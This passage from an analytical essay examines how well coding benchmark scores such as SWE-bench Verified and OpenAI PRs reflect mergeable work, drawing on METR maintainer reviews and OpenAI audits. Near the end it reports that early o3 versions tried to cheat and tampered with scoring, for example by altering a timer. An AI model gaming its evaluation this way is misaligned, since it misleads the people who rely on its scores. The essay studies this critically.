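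Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed every test, and judged that none was ready to merge. They found these faults:

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
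| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as brittle or verbose code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, passing the tests made little difference to how often a fault appeared. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a change that had passed, and 42 minutes across all 15 changes. Twenty-six minutes is about a third of the time the original work took, so an unmergeable change may still save an engineer some time. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they did not come from the projects' developers.

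Four passing changes from one old model are weak evidence. The two projects also have strict standards, while a research team writing code for a single experiment may not care about its documentation.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), fixed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. It also told them to ignore missing tests, the most common fault the first study had found.

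Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of those. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below the automatic grading scores.

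The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would once have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank when it included only models that led the field at release.

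### Tests that reject good code

OpenAI has looked for the opposite error. For its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed. The flawed problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the full set of 500, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%.

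The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. One problem concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagrams show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original developer put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, but the problem description never mentions the name. A model's solution can do what the description requires and still fail with an import error because it has no function with that name.

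Another 18.8% of the audited problems had tests for work that the description left out. In one, the original pull request fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the description covered only one of them. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

At the time, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Reviewers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249.

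The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be undeserved, since some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions. The engineers judged this to be the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the solution in training.

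METR had maintainers review 31 AI changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would have accepted a rejected change on only one of the 27 problems, though with so few problems the true rate could be as high as 19%. This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit because the two examined different questions. OpenAI asked whether a good solution could fail the tests, while METR asked whether the changes that had failed were good, and many were bad anyway.

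A short formula combines the two errors. Let *s* be the score, *a* the share of passing changes that reviewers would turn down, and *b* the share of failing changes that they would accept. The share of acceptable work is then

*s* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*) × *b*

For o3, *s* is 44%. Nobody has published *a* or *b* for OpenAI PRs, so the table borrows METR's figures from SWE-bench Verified, with *a* at one half:

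| Failing changes that are acceptable (*b*) | Acceptable work at a score of 44% |
| --- | --- |
| 4% | 24% |
| 19% | 33% |
| 39% | 44% |

The two errors would cancel out only if about four in ten of the failing changes were good. That is unlikely given METR's evidence, so the score is more likely to overstate finished work than to understate it. But the real values for OpenAI's code could be quite different.

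### Flaws that OpenAI PRs might share

OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable audit of OpenAI PRs. The grading fix shows that the evaluation has had at least one fault of this kind. The flaws in the public tests give an idea of what else an audit might find:

| Flaw | Usual effect on the score | Could it affect OpenAI PRs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests that demand one way of writing the solution | Too low | Yes, especially if the tests came from the original pull request |
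| Requirements missing from the prompt | Too low | Yes, but less likely if the author wrote the prompt to match the tests |
| Tests that check too little | Too high | Yes |
| A prompt that points to the wrong behaviour | Too low | Yes |
| Solutions available online | Too high | No, unless the code leaks |

OpenAI PRs has one clear advantage over SWE-bench, which is that the people who wrote its prompts could check them against the tests. The descriptions in SWE-bench are bug reports and requests that people wrote for each other, often followed by a long discussion. But "human-written" is a weak assurance for the tests themselves, since a test that an employee wrote for the original pull request would also count. Careful human review can also miss flaws, as it did in SWE-bench Verified, where three experts reviewed every problem before release.

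A stronger point in the evaluation's favour is that OpenAI's code is private, so a model can't look up the solutions on the public web or remember them from there. In METR's first study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes found the human solution on GitHub, a website that hosts code, and METR had to discard those attempts. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that were close to impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from later versions of the software.

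### Is it machine-learning research?

In the o3 and o4-mini card, OpenAI classed OpenAI PRs as "Real world ML research tasks". "Real world" is fair, because the tasks come from changes that employees made, but "research" is harder to defend. In the same table, OpenAI classed SWE-bench Verified as software engineering, although the two tests have nearly the same format. They differ mainly in whose code they use, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of the code in OpenAI PRs has to do with research.

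The invented warm-up task from earlier shows what the format leaves out. Before anyone could write that prompt, an engineer would have had to:

- notice that training runs were going wrong in their first steps
- suspect the learning rate, rather than the data or a bug
- run training with and without warm-up, probably several times
- decide whether the difference was real or just noise.

The items in that list make up most of the research, and somebody has settled all of them by the time the prompt exists, leaving only a few lines of code to write. Colleagues then review the code and may ask for a simpler version or question whether the change is needed at all.

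The evaluation is still relevant to research. Engineers spend time turning decisions into working code, and a model that did this reliably would free some of that time. OpenAI also claims less in the card than the label implies, saying that the test measures progress towards automating a research engineer's job.

The later label for Monorepo-Bench, software engineering and research engineering, is more accurate. OpenAI was already using it in its February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

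OpenAI's later results suggest that the parts of the job missing from the test matter, because a model can get slightly better at writing specified changes without clearly getting better at finding out what went wrong. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a slight improvement over comparison models on Monorepo-Bench. The card also introduced a debugging test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking, and models were less reliable on the problems that had taken people longer. On OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which tests whether models can diagnose faults that had held up major projects, the best of the three models compared was the older GPT-5.3-Codex, at 5.8%.

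### A lower bound on what?

OpenAI usually describes low scores as lower bounds. It lists better scaffolds, more prompting, further training and longer rollouts as ways to bring out abilities that its tests missed. This is a good argument about how many hidden tests a model could pass. o3-mini scored zero, probably in large part because it tried to use a tool that didn't exist, which shows how far a score can fall below a model's ability.

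A model's pass rate on the hidden tests is poor evidence of how much of an engineer's work it could do. In METR's first study, the pass rate was 38% but none of the reviewed changes were ready to merge, so the pass rate was not a lower bound on finished work. A better scaffold might raise the pass rate without making the code any more acceptable to a reviewer.

METR does not claim that its models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The same caveats apply to OpenAI PRs, so its scores may understate what a model could do in a team, even if they overstate how much of its code is usable as it stands.

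Cheating can also inflate a score. METR found that early versions of o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of all task attempts, according to OpenAI's summary. On one task, which was to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer. Tests that stay hidden until the model has finished are harder to tamper with. OpenAI does not say whether anyone reads the successful runs in OpenAI PRs to check for cheating.

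### What outsiders can't check

Almost everything known about the flaws in SWE-bench Verified depends on the benchmark being public. The research organisation Epoch AI runs 484 of its 500 problems on models from several companies. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed". METR took the AI-written code changes for its maintainer study from Epoch AI's runs.

None of this is possible for OpenAI PRs, so outsiders can't run Anthropic's or Google's models on it to see whether 44% was a good score in April 2025. OpenAI could run those models itself, but it would probably have to send its internal code to a competitor. Keeping the code private keeps the answers off the web, but it also prevents anyone outside OpenAI from checking the results.

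OpenAI could still do a useful check without publishing any code. It could ask the engineers who made the original changes to review a sample of model-written changes that passed the tests, mixed with human changes, without saying which were which. OpenAI already uses trained reviewers to grade GDPval, another of its tests, and describes that approach as expensive but increasingly necessary. It could also let an outside evaluator inspect some of the tasks in confidence. This would have some precedent, because OpenAI gave METR early access to o3 and some internal test results before releasing the model.
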